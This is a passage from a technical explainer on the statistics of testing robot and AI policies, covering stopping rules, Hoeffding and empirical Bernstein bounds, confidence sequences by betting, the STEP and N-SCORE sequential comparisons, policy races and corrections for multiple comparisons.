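By a common rule of thumb, the normal approximation is good enough after 30 trials. With that minimum, the stopping rule was wrong 2.5 to 3.5 times as often as it should have been. In the first column of results, the trouble comes from treating estimates as true values, not from the normal approximation, since the average of normal scores is exactly normal. If the first scores happen to have a high average or a small spread, step 3 gives too small a number and the stopping rule may stop too soon. The stopping rule also doesn't correct for repeated checks.

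A minimum of 500 trials nearly eliminated the problem in these two cases, but Mnih points out that it might not do so for other distributions. A tester who does not know how the scores are distributed cannot tell which minimum is safe.

### Bounds that need only the range

A guarantee for every distribution has to rest on something the tester does know. The usual choice is the range R of the possible scores. In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved that the average of t independent scores lies within

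R × √(ln(2/α)/(2t))

of the true value, μ, with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any number of trials fixed in advance, with no normal approximation. Solving for t gives the number of trials that brings the error below ε:

t = R² × ln(2/α)/(2ε²)

With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the formula gives 18,445 trials. It does not include the variance, so a policy whose scores hardly vary needs as many trials as one that scores 0 half of the time and 1 the other half.

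An *empirical Bernstein bound* uses the sample variance without treating it as exact. Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, built their stopping rules on a version that Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári had published the year before. It limits the error to

s × √(2 ln(3/α)/t) + 3R × ln(3/α)/t

where s is the sample standard deviation, the square root of the sample variance. The first term resembles an ordinary margin of error. The second is an allowance for scores that have not appeared yet, and it is necessary because s can be 0 even when the true variance is not. It shrinks in proportion to 1/t, much faster than the first term's 1/√t.

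Suppose that after 1,000 trials the sample standard deviation is 0.1, with R = 1 and α = 0.05. Then ln(3/α) = ln(60) = 4.094. The first term is 0.1 × √(8.189/1,000) = 0.0090 and the second is 3 × 4.094/1,000 = 0.0123, which add up to about 0.021. Hoeffding's bound gives 0.043. If the sample standard deviation stays at 0.1, the two-sided margins develop like this:

| Trials | Normal approximation | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
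|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.151 | 0.136 |
| 1,000 | 0.0062 | 0.021 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0041 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0010 | 0.0043 |

At 100 trials the range term alone is 0.123, and Hoeffding's bound is tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound. By 10,000 trials the range term is smaller than the variance term, and the empirical Bernstein margin is less than a third of Hoeffding's. This advantage depends on low variance. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound would be tighter at every number of trials. The normal approximation always gives the narrowest margin, but it carries no guarantee.

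Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, improved the constants. For scores between 0 and 1, they showed that with probability at least 1 − α the true value exceeds the observed average by no more than

√(2V × ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

Here V is the sample variance with n − 1 in the denominator. The proof combines two bounds, each with half of the error probability. The first, *Bennett's inequality*, bounds the error of an average when the true variance is known. The second limits how far the true standard deviation can exceed the sample one. Used alone with error probability α, it limits the excess to √(2 ln(1/α)/(n − 1)). After 1,000 identical scores, the true standard deviation could still be as high as 0.077 at 95% confidence.

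Maurer and Pontil's bound is one-sided, unlike the margins in the last table. A two-sided version splits α between the two directions. For the example with 1,000 trials, it gives a margin of about 0.020 instead of 0.021.

One-sided bounds are the right ones for certification. If a failure scores 1 and a success 0, the policy's average score is its failure rate, and any upper bound on the average can serve as a certificate. The table compares three such bounds, all one-sided at 95% confidence:

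| Bound | Upper limit on p after 1,000 failure-free trials | Failure-free trials to certify p0 = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, from (1 − p)^n | 0.0030 | 2,995 |
| Maurer and Pontil | 0.0086 | about 8,600 |
| Hoeffding | 0.039 | about 1.5 million |

With no failures the sample variance is 0, so Maurer and Pontil's limit comes entirely from the range term. This limit is nearly three times the exact one because the formula has to cover every possible pattern of scores. The exact formula is therefore better for a tester who only counts failures, while the general bounds are useful when scores take many values.

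### EBStop

All of these bounds hold for one planned check. Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert turned the empirical Bernstein bound into a stopping rule that can be applied after every trial. Their algorithm, *EBStop*, estimates the true value μ to within a relative error of ε, even when scores can be negative.

It treats the error probability as a budget. The check after trial t may be wrong with probability d_t, and the sequence d_1, d_2, d_3 and so on must add up to no more than α. One choice is

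d_t = α/(t(t + 1))

With α = 0.05, the allowed error probability is 0.025 at the first check, 0.0083 at the second and 0.00000005 at the thousandth. The fractions 1/(t(t + 1)) add up to 1 over an endless series of trials, so these error probabilities add up to α. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is no greater than this sum, so all the intervals contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − α.

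After each trial, EBStop does the following:

1. It calculates the average so far and the margin c_t, which is the empirical Bernstein bound with d_t in place of α.
2. It updates a lower bound on the size of μ, ignoring the sign. The lower bound L is the largest value so far of |average| − c_t, or 0 if none of these is positive.
3. It updates the upper bound U, the smallest value so far of |average| + c_t.
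4. It stops if (1 + ε)L ≥ (1 − ε)U.

The estimate's magnitude is halfway between (1 + ε)L and (1 − ε)U, and its sign is that of the current average. The rule can keep the best bounds so far because all the intervals hold at once, so a tighter early interval remains valid later.

If every interval is correct, so that |μ| lies between L and U, the estimate is within ε|μ| of μ. The rule averages (1 + ε)L and (1 − ε)U, and when it stops, (1 + ε)L is the larger of the two. The estimate's size is therefore at most (1 + ε)L, which is at most (1 + ε)|μ|, and at least (1 − ε)U, which is at least (1 − ε)|μ|. Its sign is right because the rule can stop only once an interval excludes zero.

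For instance, with ε = 0.1, L = 0.46 and U = 0.56, (1 + ε)L is 0.506 and (1 − ε)U is 0.504. The rule stops and returns their average, 0.505. Even if the true value were 0.46 or 0.56, this estimate would be off by less than 10%.

A rule that can stop at any time needs a wider margin than a single planned check. At trial 1,000, ln(3/d_t) is 17.9, whereas ln(3/α) for the single check is 4.1. With a sample standard deviation of 0.1, the margin is 0.073, more than three times the single check's 0.021.

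Much of the budget goes on checks that have no chance of stopping the trials. *EBGStop*, the geometric version, wastes less of it by dividing the trials into blocks, each longer than the last by a fixed factor, and giving one share of the budget to each block. If each block is 10% longer than the last, only about 72 have begun by trial 1,000. EBGStop can still stop in the middle of a block, which saves trials when the answer becomes clear before the block ends. It uses another result by Audibert and his colleagues, a form of the bound that holds for every trial in a block at once if the tester multiplies the logarithm by the growth factor. With the default settings in Mnih's thesis, the margin at trial 1,000 falls from 0.073 to about 0.053.

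The same margins also work for an absolute error. Mnih's rule *EBAStop* stops once c_t is no larger than ε. When the variance or ε is large, Hoeffding's fixed number of trials can be smaller, and the tester may not know beforehand which method will finish first. Mnih therefore runs both on the same trials, gives each half of α, and stops when either does. For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.01, halving α raises Hoeffding's number only from about 26,500 to 30,000, so the combined rule never needs more than 30,000 trials.

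### How the number of trials depends on variance and range

Apart from a constant factor and logarithms, EBStop needs a number of trials proportional to the larger of

σ²/(ε²μ²) and R/(ε|μ|)

The expression σ²/(ε²μ²), which also appears in the plug-in rule, is the number of trials that brings the standard error down to ε|μ|. The expression R/(ε|μ|) allows for rare extreme scores. If a score of R appears with probability q, it adds about qR to the average. To be sure that the estimate of μ is right to within ε|μ|, the tester must rule out any q larger than ε|μ|/R, which takes a multiple of R/(ε|μ|) trials, as in the zero-failure test. When a rare catastrophe carries a heavy penalty, R can be so large that running this many trials is impractical.

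When μ = 0.5, R = 1, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the two expressions are 400 and 200, so the variance determines the number of trials. If σ is 0.01 instead, they are 4 and 200, so the range determines it, and making the scores even steadier would not reduce the number of trials.

An older rule by Domingo and colleagues, *Nonmonotonic Adaptive Sampling* (NAS), is built the same way as EBStop but uses Hoeffding's bound. Its number of trials grows with R²/(ε²μ²), which is 40,000 in both cases. For pass/fail scores the variance is μ(1 − μ), so when μ is small EBStop needs about 1/(ε²μ) trials and NAS needs about 1/(ε²μ²), or 1/μ times as many.

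Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross proved in 2000 how much room for improvement remains. For scores that are never negative, any rule with the same guarantee needs on average at least a constant times the larger of σ²/(ε²μ²) and R/(ε|μ|), multiplied by ln(2/α). Their own algorithm, *AA*, achieves this up to a constant factor. It has three stages:

1. It makes a rough estimate of μ by adding up scores until the total passes a fixed threshold, then dividing the threshold by the number of trials.
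2. It runs fresh trials in pairs and estimates the variance from half the squared difference within each pair. The rough estimate of μ determines how many pairs it needs.
3. It combines both estimates to calculate the final number of trials, and returns the average score over that many.

The first stage can be a stopping rule by itself. With pass/fail scoring, if a failure scores 1 and both ε and α are 0.1, the tester runs trials until the 948th failure. Under the normal approximation, the tester would stop after about 270 failures, so the guarantee requires about three and a half times as many trials.

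EBStop's requirement exceeds the minimum by a logarithm of R/(ε|μ|) because it constructs an interval after every trial. The blocks in EBGStop reduce this to the logarithm of a logarithm, which is small in any realistic problem. AA has no extra factor, but it needs a running total that never falls, and a score that subtracts points for damage breaks this condition. The tester could add a constant to make every score positive, but a 10% error in the shifted average is a different percentage error in the original one.

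### The simulations of 2008

Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert compared the rules on artificial scores, running each rule 100 times per case with ε and α both set to 0.1. In one experiment, each score was the average of between 1 and 1,000 random numbers from 0 to 1. The true value was always 0.5, but averaging more numbers lowered the variance. NAS took about the same number of trials whatever the variance. EBStop and EBGStop took fewer as the variance fell, and EBGStop with its default settings beat all the other rules in every case.

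AA improved at first and then levelled off. Mnih repeated the experiment in his thesis with ε = 0.01, and AA took the same number of trials whether each score averaged 50, 100 or 1,000 values, although the variance was 20 times smaller at 1,000 than at 50. EBStop also levelled off, as expected from the range term, but at a lower variance.

Another experiment kept the variance small and lowered the true value μ from 0.9 to 0.1. NAS fell further behind, roughly in proportion to 1/μ, which is consistent with the theory. The same happened with pass/fail scores when μ was small. But for pass/fail scores with μ at 0.5 or 0.9, a geometric version of NAS needed fewer trials than even the best version of EBGStop. The variance of pass/fail scores is greatest when μ is 0.5, so an empirical Bernstein bound gains little there from using the sample variance.

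Surprisingly, AA did not need the fewest trials, even though it has the best theoretical guarantee. Mnih and colleagues attribute this to the trials AA uses for intermediate estimates, whereas EBStop uses every score in its stopping condition. The theory ignores constant factors, which matter more than an extra logarithmic factor at practical sample sizes. Mnih and colleagues expect AA to need the fewest trials when ε and μ are extremely small.

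The clearest weakness of all these rules is that they are too cautious. Mnih tested them on 17 distributions and counted how often the relative error exceeded the permitted level, which was 1% in the experiment with ε = 0.01 and 10% in the others. Mnih ran each rule 1,700 times. The guarantee allowed about 170 of those runs to exceed the permitted error, but none did. By the rule of three, the average error probability over these cases was probably below 0.2%, compared with the 10% that the tester had accepted. The rules therefore run many trials that the stated guarantee does not require. Mnih attributes this to adding up error probabilities over all the checks and to looseness in the bounds themselves.

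### Confidence sequences and betting

EBStop's intervals form a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, all contain the true value. The tester can stop at any time and for any reason, even an unplanned one such as a broken robot or a budget cut, and the latest interval is still valid.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct confidence sequences without dividing α among the checks. They consider a possible value m for the policy's average score and imagine a gambler who bets against it. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each trial, the gambler chooses a number λ, using only the results so far, and the next score X multiplies the wealth by

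1 + λ(X − m)

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the rules limit λ so that the wealth can never become negative. If m is the true average, X − m is zero on average and the game is fair, however the gambler bets. In a fair game, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α (*Ville's inequality*, 1939). So if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for 95% confidence, the tester can exclude m. The confidence interval at any time is the set of values of m not yet excluded.

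Pass/fail trials make a simple case. Let a failure score 1, and let the gambler bet that the failure rate is below m = 0.001. The *stake* is the share of the wealth that the gambler loses if the next trial fails:

| Stake | Failure-free trials to reach a wealth of 20 | Extra trials after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | cannot recover |
| 90% | 3,327 | 2,560 |
| 50% | 5,987 | 1,390 |

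A gambler who stakes everything multiplies their wealth by 1/(1 − m) with each success. After n successes the wealth is 1/(1 − m)^n, which reaches 1/α exactly when (1 − m)^n falls to α. This is the zero-failure test, which ends at the first failure. Staking 90% reproduces Wald's likelihood ratio for p1 = 0.0001 with the strict upper limit of 20, where each failure divides the ratio by ten. A gambler who stakes less recovers more quickly from failures but takes longer to certify a perfect policy.

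With finer scores, the best bet size depends on the variance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend betting more when the sample variance is small and less as trials accumulate, with a cap that keeps the gambler from losing more than half or three quarters of the wealth on one trial. Because the true value may lie on either side of m, they also split the initial wealth between a gambler who bets on higher scores and one who bets on lower scores.

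The sample variance is safer to use here than in the plug-in rule. If the early scores give too small a variance, the gambler bets too much and probably loses money, so the tester needs more trials to exclude a wrong value. But the game against the true value stays fair however poor the estimate is, so the probability of a false certificate stays below α.

In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the betting intervals were much narrower than earlier ones when the scores had low variance and an asymmetric distribution. On pass/fail scores with an average of 0.5, they were about as wide as the others. Betting intervals need not be symmetric around the sample average, and the simulations suggest this is part of their advantage.

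The paper also gives a simpler empirical Bernstein interval that the tester can calculate directly. When the number of trials n is fixed in advance, the interval's margin approaches σ × √(2 ln(2/α)/n) as n grows, the same as if the tester had known the variance. Bounds with this property are called *sharp*. A two-sided interval from Maurer and Pontil's bound has ln(4/α) in place of ln(2/α), so at 95% confidence it needs about 19% more trials for the same margin. Even a sharp interval needs almost twice as many trials as the normal approximation.

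Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, report that Wang and Ramdas made Maurer and Pontil's bound sharp as well in 2025, by dividing the error probability unequally between the two halves of the proof. Their own paper concerns the variance itself, for which a tester may want an interval to plan further trials or to judge how consistent a policy is.

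Maurer and Pontil's limit on the standard deviation assumes that the sample variance fluctuates nearly as much as it possibly could. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas instead estimate that fluctuation from the data. They predict each score from the earlier ones, square the prediction errors, and apply an empirical Bernstein bound to the squares. Inaccurate predictions only make the squared errors larger on average, so they cannot invalidate an upper limit on the variance. A lower limit needs a further correction. In their experiments, the resulting intervals were substantially narrower than Maurer and Pontil's.

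These intervals are valid at any stopping time. The trials need not be independent, as long as the average and variance of each score, given the earlier ones, stay constant. The scores must lie within a range that the tester knows before the first trial.

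## How many trials show which of two policies is better?

In a comparison of two policies, luck affects both scores. If an old policy succeeds in 12 of 20 trials and a new one in 14, the new one may have scored higher only because it had easier starting positions.

### The fixed-size formula

Let a be the old policy's true success rate and b the new one's, and suppose the tester runs each policy n times. The observed rates have variances a(1 − a)/n and b(1 − b)/n. If the trials are independent the variances add, so the standard error of the observed difference is

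s = √((a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))/n)

By the normal approximation, two equally good policies show a difference of more than 1.96s in one direction or the other 5% of the time. A tester with an error probability of 5% therefore announces a difference only when it exceeds 1.96s. For a power of 80%, the true difference must be another 0.84s beyond that threshold, which makes b − a equal to 2.80s. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

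n = 7.85 × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))/(b − a)²

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.7, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.45/0.01, or 353 trials per policy. A common variant that sets the threshold as if the two rates were equal gives 356. Telling 0.6 from 0.7 therefore takes roughly 355 trials per policy, or 710 in all.

Because the difference is squared, halving it makes the test about four times as long. For an old policy with a success rate of 0.6:

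| New policy's success rate | Difference | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 79 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | about 355 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | about 1,470 |
| 0.61 | 0.01 | about 37,500 |

Some testers allow a 5% error in each direction. They reason that two real policies are never exactly equal, so a test can name the wrong policy as better in only one direction. This lowers the threshold to 1.645s and the number of trials from 355 to about 280.

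With 60 trials of each policy, the most that robot studies usually run, the chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 is only about 21%. At that sample size, the observed difference must be at least about 0.17 to be significant, so a true difference of 0.10 is detected only when the trials greatly exaggerate it. With 10 trials each, the chance of detecting a difference stays below 80% even if the new policy never fails.

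Large differences take far fewer trials to detect. In the invented example, the fast policy succeeds 80% of the time and the cautious one 50%, so about 36 trials of each would show that the fast policy succeeds more often. The fast policy is still worse overall because of its rare catastrophes.

The same formula works for failure rates. Telling a failure rate of 0.001 from one of 0.002 takes 7.85 × 0.002995/0.000001, or about 23,500 trials per policy. That is nearly eight times the 2,995 failure-free trials that certify a rate below 0.001. More generally, telling a small rate p from 2p takes about 23.5/p trials per policy, during which the better policy fails 23 or 24 times on average.

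Small rates have low variance, which reduces the number of trials needed. Detecting the same difference of 0.001 between success rates of 0.500 and 0.501 would take 3.9 million trials per policy.

### Running both policies from the same starting conditions

Part of the noise in a comparison comes from the conditions of each trial. If a cup starts near the edge of the table, both policies may drop it. *Pairing* removes some of this noise by giving both policies the same starting conditions, or the same random seed in a simulator, and then looking at the difference within each pair. If X is the old policy's score and Y the new one's, the variance of the difference is

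Var(Y − X) = Var(Y) + Var(X) − 2Cov(Y, X)

The covariance, Cov(Y, X), is positive when the two policies tend to do well under the same conditions. It is zero when the conditions of one policy's trial are independent of the other's.

Suppose both policies face the same 100 starting positions, with these results:

| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy succeeds | 55 | 5 |
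| Old policy fails | 15 | 25 |

The success rates are again 0.6 and 0.7. The difference is +1 in 15 pairs, −1 in 5 and 0 in the other 80, so its average is 0.10 and its variance is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, compared with 0.45 without pairing. If these proportions held in the long run, the tester would need about 7.85 × 0.19/0.01 = 149 pairs, instead of roughly 355 trials of each policy. In the best case, the new policy succeeds wherever the old one does, and about 71 pairs are enough.

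Pairing doesn't help if the outcome depends mainly on chance events during the trial, such as a slipping grip or the policy's own random choices, because the starting position then has little effect on either result. Pairing increases the number of trials needed if the policies have opposite strengths. Suppose that both succeed from 30 of the 100 positions, only the new one from 40 and only the old one from 30. The success rates are still 0.6 and 0.7, but the variance rises to 0.69 and the number of pairs needed rises to about 540.

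When failures are rare, pairing reduces the number of trials needed only if the two policies fail under the same conditions. If a policy with a failure rate of 0.002 fails under every condition that defeats a policy with a rate of 0.001, comparing them takes about 7,800 pairs of trials instead of 23,500 unpaired trials of each policy. If the two never fail under the same conditions, pairing saves practically nothing.

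On hardware, a person can restore a scene only approximately. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder and colleagues mention small errors in resetting objects and shifts in camera position. They also warn about using tests that assume independent trials on paired results. If the covariance between the paired results is negative, such a test underestimates the noise, and its error rate can exceed the intended limit. If the covariance is positive, false positives are rarer, but the benefit of pairing is lost. For data already collected in pairs, they suggest picking one policy at random for each starting condition and ignoring the other's result, which restores independence but discards half of the trials.

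### STEP: stopping once the evidence is strong enough

The fixed-size formula depends on the true difference between the policies, so a tester who guesses it wrongly runs too many trials or too few. A sequential comparison adapts the number of trials to the results. But the tester can't repeat an ordinary test after each trial, because every repeat adds another chance of a false alarm.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a method for comparing two policies using pass/fail trials. Before starting, the tester chooses α and the maximum number of trials per policy, N. After n trials of each policy, the decision depends only on n and the two success counts. For each n, STEP divides the possible pairs of counts into a region where the tester declares the new policy better, one where the tester declares the old policy better,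 and one where testing continues.

A computer builds these regions before the first trial, in the following way:

1. It spreads α evenly over the trials. With α = 0.05 and N = 500, each trial adds 0.0001 to the permitted chance of a false announcement.
2. It considers about 100 cases in which both policies have the same success rate, from near 0 to near 1. These are the cases in which a false announcement is most likely.
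3. For each case, it calculates the probability of reaching each pair of counts without having stopped earlier.
4. It makes the announcement region as large as possible while keeping the chance of a false announcement, in every case, within the total permitted so far. This is a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimization that software solves quickly.
5. It moves on to the next trial and repeats steps 3 and 4.

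The calculation favours stopping at pairs of counts that equally good policies would rarely produce. For example, if both policies succeed half of the time, the chance that the new one succeeds in all of its first five trials and the old one fails in all of its first five is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. Stopping there uses little of the permitted error. On the edge of a region, STEP may stop the test only with a certain probability, so that it uses all of the permitted error.

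Snyder and colleagues tested STEP on 45 pairs of success rates, simulating 5,000 series of trials for each pair. They compared it with two earlier sequential methods: Lai's, which relies on the normal approximation, and SAVI, which, like a confidence sequence, stays valid however long testing continues. They also included a version of Wald's test that uses the true success rates. Real testers don't have those rates, but the comparison shows how much room for improvement is left. All of these methods kept to the 5% limit. Barnard's test, a standard test for a fixed number of trials, exceeded it when they applied it repeatedly.

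When the policies' success rates differed by 30 percentage points, all the sequential methods stopped at about the same time. The methods differed more when the rates were only 10 points apart. STEP and Lai's method detected that difference more often than SAVI when the rates were near 50%. When the rates were near 0% or 100%, where the normal approximation is poor, STEP was much faster than Lai's method.

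They then applied the methods to recorded trials of real and simulated robots, to see when each would have stopped. The numbers are trials per policy, and α was 0.05 on the real robots and 0.01 in simulation:

| Comparison | Observed success rates | Trials recorded | STEP | SAVI | Lai | Wald's test with known rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel (real) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
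| Cleaning up a spill (real) | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Carrot on a plate, more or less clutter (real) | 59% and 68% | 100 | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Carrot on a plate, two models (real) | 68% and 76% | 100 | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 | 33 | 36 | 26 |
| Aubergine in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 | 192 | 125 | 128 |
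| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 | 329 | 417 | 135 |

The towel test compared two versions of one policy, the second with 70,000 more training steps. The spill test compared one policy's results with familiar and unfamiliar objects, which is the same statistical problem. Both comparisons needed far fewer than 50 trials per policy. Raising the limit N from 50 to 500 only moved STEP's stopping point from 19 to 23 trials for the towel and from 8 to 13 for the spill, so a tester who is unsure how many trials to allow can set a high limit.

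In the carrot tests, no method could detect a 9-point or an 8-point difference after 100 trials of each policy, and the policy with the higher running success rate sometimes changed. Snyder and colleagues estimate that if the observed rates were the true ones, even Wald's test with known rates would need a limit of about 500 trials per policy for an 80% chance of a decision. The fixed-size formula gives similar numbers, about 445 and 490. Snyder and colleagues stress that an undecided test does not show that two policies are equally good.

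Over the three simulated tasks, STEP took 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 for SAVI and 578 for Lai's method. STEP's 32% reduction relative to Lai's method is the largest the paper claims, but it is partly due to the order in which successes and failures happened to occur. When the researchers generated 400 new series with the same success rates, STEP averaged 499 trials, SAVI 606 and Lai's method 672.

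The saving is even larger compared with a fixed test of 500 trials per task, but that number was arbitrary. A tester who already knew the three differences could have planned fixed tests with a total of about 540 trials per policy, at 80% power and the same α. Much of the advantage of a sequential test is therefore that the tester doesn't have to guess the difference beforehand.

STEP works only for pass/fail results, and it assumes every trial is an independent draw from the same conditions. The towel trials used each of five starting positions ten times, so their result strictly applies only to those five.

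### What partial credit gains

For scores between 0 and 1 with a given average μ, pass/fail scoring has the largest possible variance, μ(1 − μ). Partial credit can reduce it. The fixed-size formula also works for graded scores, with the sum of the two variances in place of a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 392 trials of each policy if both have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 98 if both have a standard deviation of 0.25.

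*Beyond Binary Success* extends sequential comparison to graded scores with a method called N-SCORE. It resembles the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, except that the gambler bets that the new policy is better than the old one. Each pair of trials multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(new score − old score)

The gambler chooses λ between 0 and 1 before each pair of trials. If the new policy is no better, the game is at best fair, so the tester can announce an improvement once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. Each pair can at most double the wealth, so reaching 20 takes at least five pairs, even if the new policy always scores 1 and the old one always scores 0.

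Larger bets make the wealth grow faster when the new policy usually wins, but shrink it more when the results alternate. With λ = 0.5, scores of 0.9 for the new policy and 0.5 for the old one multiply the wealth by 1.2. If the next pair reverses the scores, it multiplies the wealth by 0.8, and the gambler has lost 4% even though the policies have equal total scores. N-SCORE sorts past scores into bins, estimates how often each combination occurs, and sets λ for the fastest expected growth. Crude bins may make the test slower but cannot invalidate it, because the wealth is calculated from the exact scores.

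This method does not strictly require discarding half of a paired data set as a precaution. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages even when the two scores are correlated, so the bet remains fair as long as one pair does not influence the next.

Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to recorded trials from a Toyota Research Institute study. It compared policies pretrained on many tasks and then adapted to one with policies trained from scratch on that task alone. The graders had divided each task into steps of equal weight, giving six to eight possible scores. The totals below cover five tasks and both policies in each setting:

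| Setting | Fixed number of trials | STEP, pass/fail | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Partial-credit scoring required 53% fewer trials than STEP in simulation and 24% fewer on real robots. It also settled two real-robot comparisons, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, that no method could settle using pass/fail scores from 50 trials per policy. One simulated task and one real task remained undecided with either kind of score.

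Most of this gain comes from the partial-credit scores. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas' method, applied to the same score differences, took 604 simulated trials and 260 real ones, about as many as N-SCORE. When Snyder and colleagues generated artificial pass/fail results, N-SCORE took about 118 trials on average and STEP took 95, so STEP remains the better choice if only pass or fail matters.

N-SCORE has a clearer advantage on data from RoboArena, a benchmark in which several sites test policies on real robots. Using continuous scores for four policies, it distinguished every pair in 1,419 trials. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas' method used 1,881 trials and left one pair undecided. STEP, using only passes and failures from the same trials, used 1,979 and also left one pair undecided.

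Partial credit, however, ranks policies by their average progress, so a policy that reliably completes most steps can beat one that finishes the job more often. The tester has to choose the weights before the trials and be willing to act on the resulting ranking.

### Races among many policies

If a developer only wants to find the best of ten policies, running all ten equally often wastes trials on those that are clearly worse. In a *race*, the developer runs one trial of every remaining policy in each round, updates their confidence intervals, and drops any policy whose upper limit is below another's lower limit. The race ends when one policy is left or the rounds run out.

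In 1993, Maron and Moore introduced the *Hoeffding race*, which uses Hoeffding's bound to compute its intervals. The *empirical Bernstein race* of Mnih and colleagues uses the empirical Bernstein bound instead. With M candidates and at most N rounds, both races set each interval's error probability to α/(MN), so the probability that all the intervals are correct is at least 1 − α.

Let Δ be the amount by which a candidate's true average falls short of the best one's. For the Hoeffding race, define

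n = 8R² × ln(2MN/α)/Δ²

For the empirical Bernstein race, let Σ be the sum of that candidate's standard deviation and the best one's, and define

n = (8Σ² + 18RΔ) × ln(4MN/α)/Δ²

Each n is rounded up to a whole number. Mnih and colleagues show that the total number of trials is at most twice the sum of n over all candidates except the best. The sum is doubled to cover the trials of the best candidate, which is tested for as long as its closest rival.

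The range and the variance affect these numbers in the same way as in NAS and EBStop. For ten candidates with R = 1, Δ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and N = 20,000:

| Standard deviation of each candidate | n for the Hoeffding race | n for the empirical Bernstein race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 12,700 | about 3,500 |
| 0.5 | about 12,700 | about 16,300 |

These are upper limits, and races usually finish sooner. If the observed averages are close to the true ones, two Hoeffding intervals stop overlapping once each margin is less than half of Δ, which takes about 3,200 trials of each candidate in this example. That is still nine times the 355 trials that the fixed test needs to compare 0.6 and 0.7, but the race also has to allow for ten candidates and thousands of checks.

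A race also needs extra trials because it compares a separate interval for each policy. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), a paper on ranking robot policies, notes that this has less power than testing the difference directly. If both averages have the same standard error, their difference has a standard error √2 times as large. A direct test therefore detects a difference larger than √2 times one interval's margin, while the two intervals separate only when the difference exceeds twice that margin. Because margins shrink with the square root of the number of trials, waiting for the intervals to separate takes about twice as many trials, even at the same error probability.

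Mnih and colleagues tested the two races on choosing a setting for nearest-neighbour models, which make a prediction from the k most similar examples in a data set. There were 11 candidates, with k from 1 to 1,024. The table shows the share of trials each race saved, compared with testing every candidate for every round, and how many candidates were left at the end:

| Data set | Hoeffding: trials saved | Candidates left | Empirical Bernstein: trials saved | Candidates left |
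|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARCOS (forces at a robot arm's joint) | 0.0% | 11 | 44.9% | 4 |
| Covertype2 (type of forest) | 14.9% | 8 | 29.3% | 5 |
| Local (artificial data) | 6.0% | 9 | 33.1% | 6 |

Using the variance helped most on SARCOS, where the range of possible scores was much larger than their usual spread. It helped least on Covertype2, where each prediction was either right or wrong. No race ended with a single winner. These experiments chose among prediction models, and even SARCOS involved no trials of a robot policy. The theory requires independent scores, but these came from a procedure that reuses the same data, though Mnih and colleagues report similar results with separate test data.

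Heidrich-Meisner and Igel applied both kinds of race to policies in their 2009 paper, *Hoeffding and Bernstein races for selecting policies in evolutionary direct policy search*. Evolutionary search makes random variants of a policy, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. In every generation it must choose among variants based on noisy test results, and it can use a race to set how many trials each variant gets.

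### Correcting for many comparisons

A developer who wants a full ranking of M policies has to compare M(M − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten policies. If all ten were equally good and the developer tested each pair at the 5% significance level, they would wrongly find a difference in 2.25 pairs on average.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides α equally among the pairs, much as EBStop divides it among checks, which keeps the chance of any false announcement at or below α. Stricter tests need more trials, but the increase is gradual:

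| Policies | Pairs | Error probability per pair | Trials per policy to tell 0.6 from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | about 355 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.83% | about 545 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.11% | about 760 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.026% | about 910 |

Comparing 190 pairs instead of one requires about 2.6 times as many trials per policy. If the developer still ran only 355 trials per policy, the power for any one pair among ten policies would fall from 80% to about 32%.

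A developer needs to correct for running several tests if it would announce any single success, but not if its claim requires every test to pass. Snyder and colleagues ran their three simulated comparisons at 1% each and added these up to an error probability of 3% for the claim that one model was better on all three tasks. This is stricter than necessary. If the claim is false, the model is no better on at least one task, and the test on that task has at most a 1% chance of passing it. Since all three tests must pass, the claim's error probability is also at most 1%.

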